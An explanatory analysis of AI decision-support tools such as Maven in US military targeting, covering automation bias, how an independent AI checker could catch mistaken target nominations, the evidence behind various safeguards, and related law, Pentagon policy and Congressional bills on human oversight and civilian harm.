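*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up this work while cutting civilian-protection staff. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which draws on Turse's reporting, service members use Maven and another tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of targets. In The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. The official may be right, but neither article gives the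 share of errors that Maven catches.

Critics expect people to over-trust an AI checker too. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that language models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. They also argue that precise identification helps little if speed and volume leave no time to catch mistakes. A checker that writes "no sign of civilian use" could reassure a reviewer even if it had searched only the old record.

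Whether another AI check helps depends on how many errors it misses and how much less careful reviewers become because of it. Suppose reviewers alone miss 20 per cent of wrong nominations. The army adds an AI checker that also misses 20 per cent but uses unrelated evidence, and the army always acts on the checker's flags. If the reviewers then relax until they miss 60 per cent, the two together miss 12 per cent. If the reviewers stopped looking altogether, the army would miss 20 per cent, the same as before.

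If the checker instead reads the same database and misses 90 per cent of the errors, the reviewers and checker together miss more errors than the reviewers originally did alone once the reviewers' own miss rate rises above about 22 per cent. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to provide a check that didn't exist. With no second check to catch what reviewers miss, any relaxation on their part makes the result worse.

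Critics are therefore right about weak checkers but probably too pessimistic about good ones. Still, a checker that is good at catching one kind of error may be useless for another. Software that spots playgrounds won't notice a clinic inside a barracks that looks unchanged, and if reviewers become less careful about both, they will approve more strikes on clinics. The screen should list what the program searched, with dates, and what it did not search.

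To be independent, an AI checker needs evidence that the first system did not use, such as new images, public maps and lists of schools and hospitals. It should examine the site without seeing the military label or the first system's reasons, because a language model could otherwise repeat them. It should also answer "What civilian uses could this place have?" instead of "Is this target valid?", because asking about civilian uses invites a broader search.

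A second model from another company might help catch errors, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and an enemy can fool both by feeding them false images. The army would have to test the two systems on the same known errors and count how often both fail, because separate accuracy figures from the vendors can't show this.

### Which safeguards have been tested in targeting?

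Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine and other civilian work.

| Safeguard | Mistake it addresses | Where the evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second source | All reviewers rely on one outdated record | Investigations of past attacks |
| Blocking age limit | Hurried staff dismiss a correct warning | Press accounts of Minab, where officers could override warnings |
| Automatic comparison with images and maps | Nobody notices that a site has changed | Targeting experts' proposals; reports that Maven's new checks have found anomalies |
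| Judgment recorded first | The recommendation shapes the reviewer's view | Medicine and other civilian experiments |
| Minimum review time | Reviewers have no time to question the machine | Civilian experiments |
| Explanations | Reviewers reject good advice | A replica of a military targeting system; medicine |
| Calibrated confidence | Reviewers believe an inflated score | An Air Force test that exposed the problem; civilian experiments on displays |
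| Training | Reviewers don't recognise bad advice | Medicine, simulated flying and a non-randomised comparison of cadets with civilians |
| Planted errors | Nobody knows the reviewers' miss rate | Airport security |
| Red teams and civilian-harm specialists | Nobody has the job of objecting | US commanders' experience |

The study using a replica targeting system comes the closest of these to a controlled test in realistic conditions, but it measured how willing people were to approve strikes rather than how well they caught wrong targets.

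### What the rules require

Under the law of war, what counts as a feasible effort to verify a target depends on the circumstances, which leaves room for argument about speed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This advocacy group's reading of the law is persuasive for fixed targets in a planned campaign, but less clearly so for a launcher that is about to fire, where waiting could also lead to deaths. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards.

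The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend it to decision-support systems. They would require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, auditable logs, and legal review of the software itself. The logs would help investigators. Reviews at every stage would add much less if the reviewers all still read the same record.

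Kahn and colleagues quote two international texts on automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the first, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, by October 2024. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and says that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The second, a provisional text from a UN expert group on autonomous weapons dated May 2025, goes beyond training and calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias as much as possible. Neither passage sets a miss rate or explains how an army should measure one.

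American civilian-harm policy still exists, although Crootof describes it as scrapped. The Pentagon adopted its action plan in 2022, and federal law requires it to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training. But according to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the programme had lost staff, its data platform was no longer funded and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

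In April, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size. His plan would let every regional command have specialists again and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The plan was still a proposal when ProPublica reported on it. In September the United States did not attend a meeting of the international group on civilian harm it had co-founded, although the Pentagon says it remains committed to this work (ProPublica's *Empty Seat*).

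Congress has focused on keeping people in charge. A Senate provision is meant to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Senator Adam Schiff's separate HALO Act would add oversight of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and make people in the chain of command responsible for using lethal technology (Güldoğan, 2026, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*). These rules could matter a great deal for weapons that choose their own targets, but a requirement for human authority alone would not have stopped the Minab strike, because people reviewed and approved that target.

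The House bill would also create a programme to report, track and fix problems with the Pentagon's AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could reveal repeated errors if it counts wrong target nominations as incidents even when reviewers stop them. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) still listed the defence authorisation as a bill in mid-November.

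*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after an attack causes grave civilian harm. Pausing a whole campaign could give the enemy time to recover. A narrower rule could suspend attacks only on fixed sites whose evidence was as old as that behind the mistaken strike, until someone had rechecked those sites.
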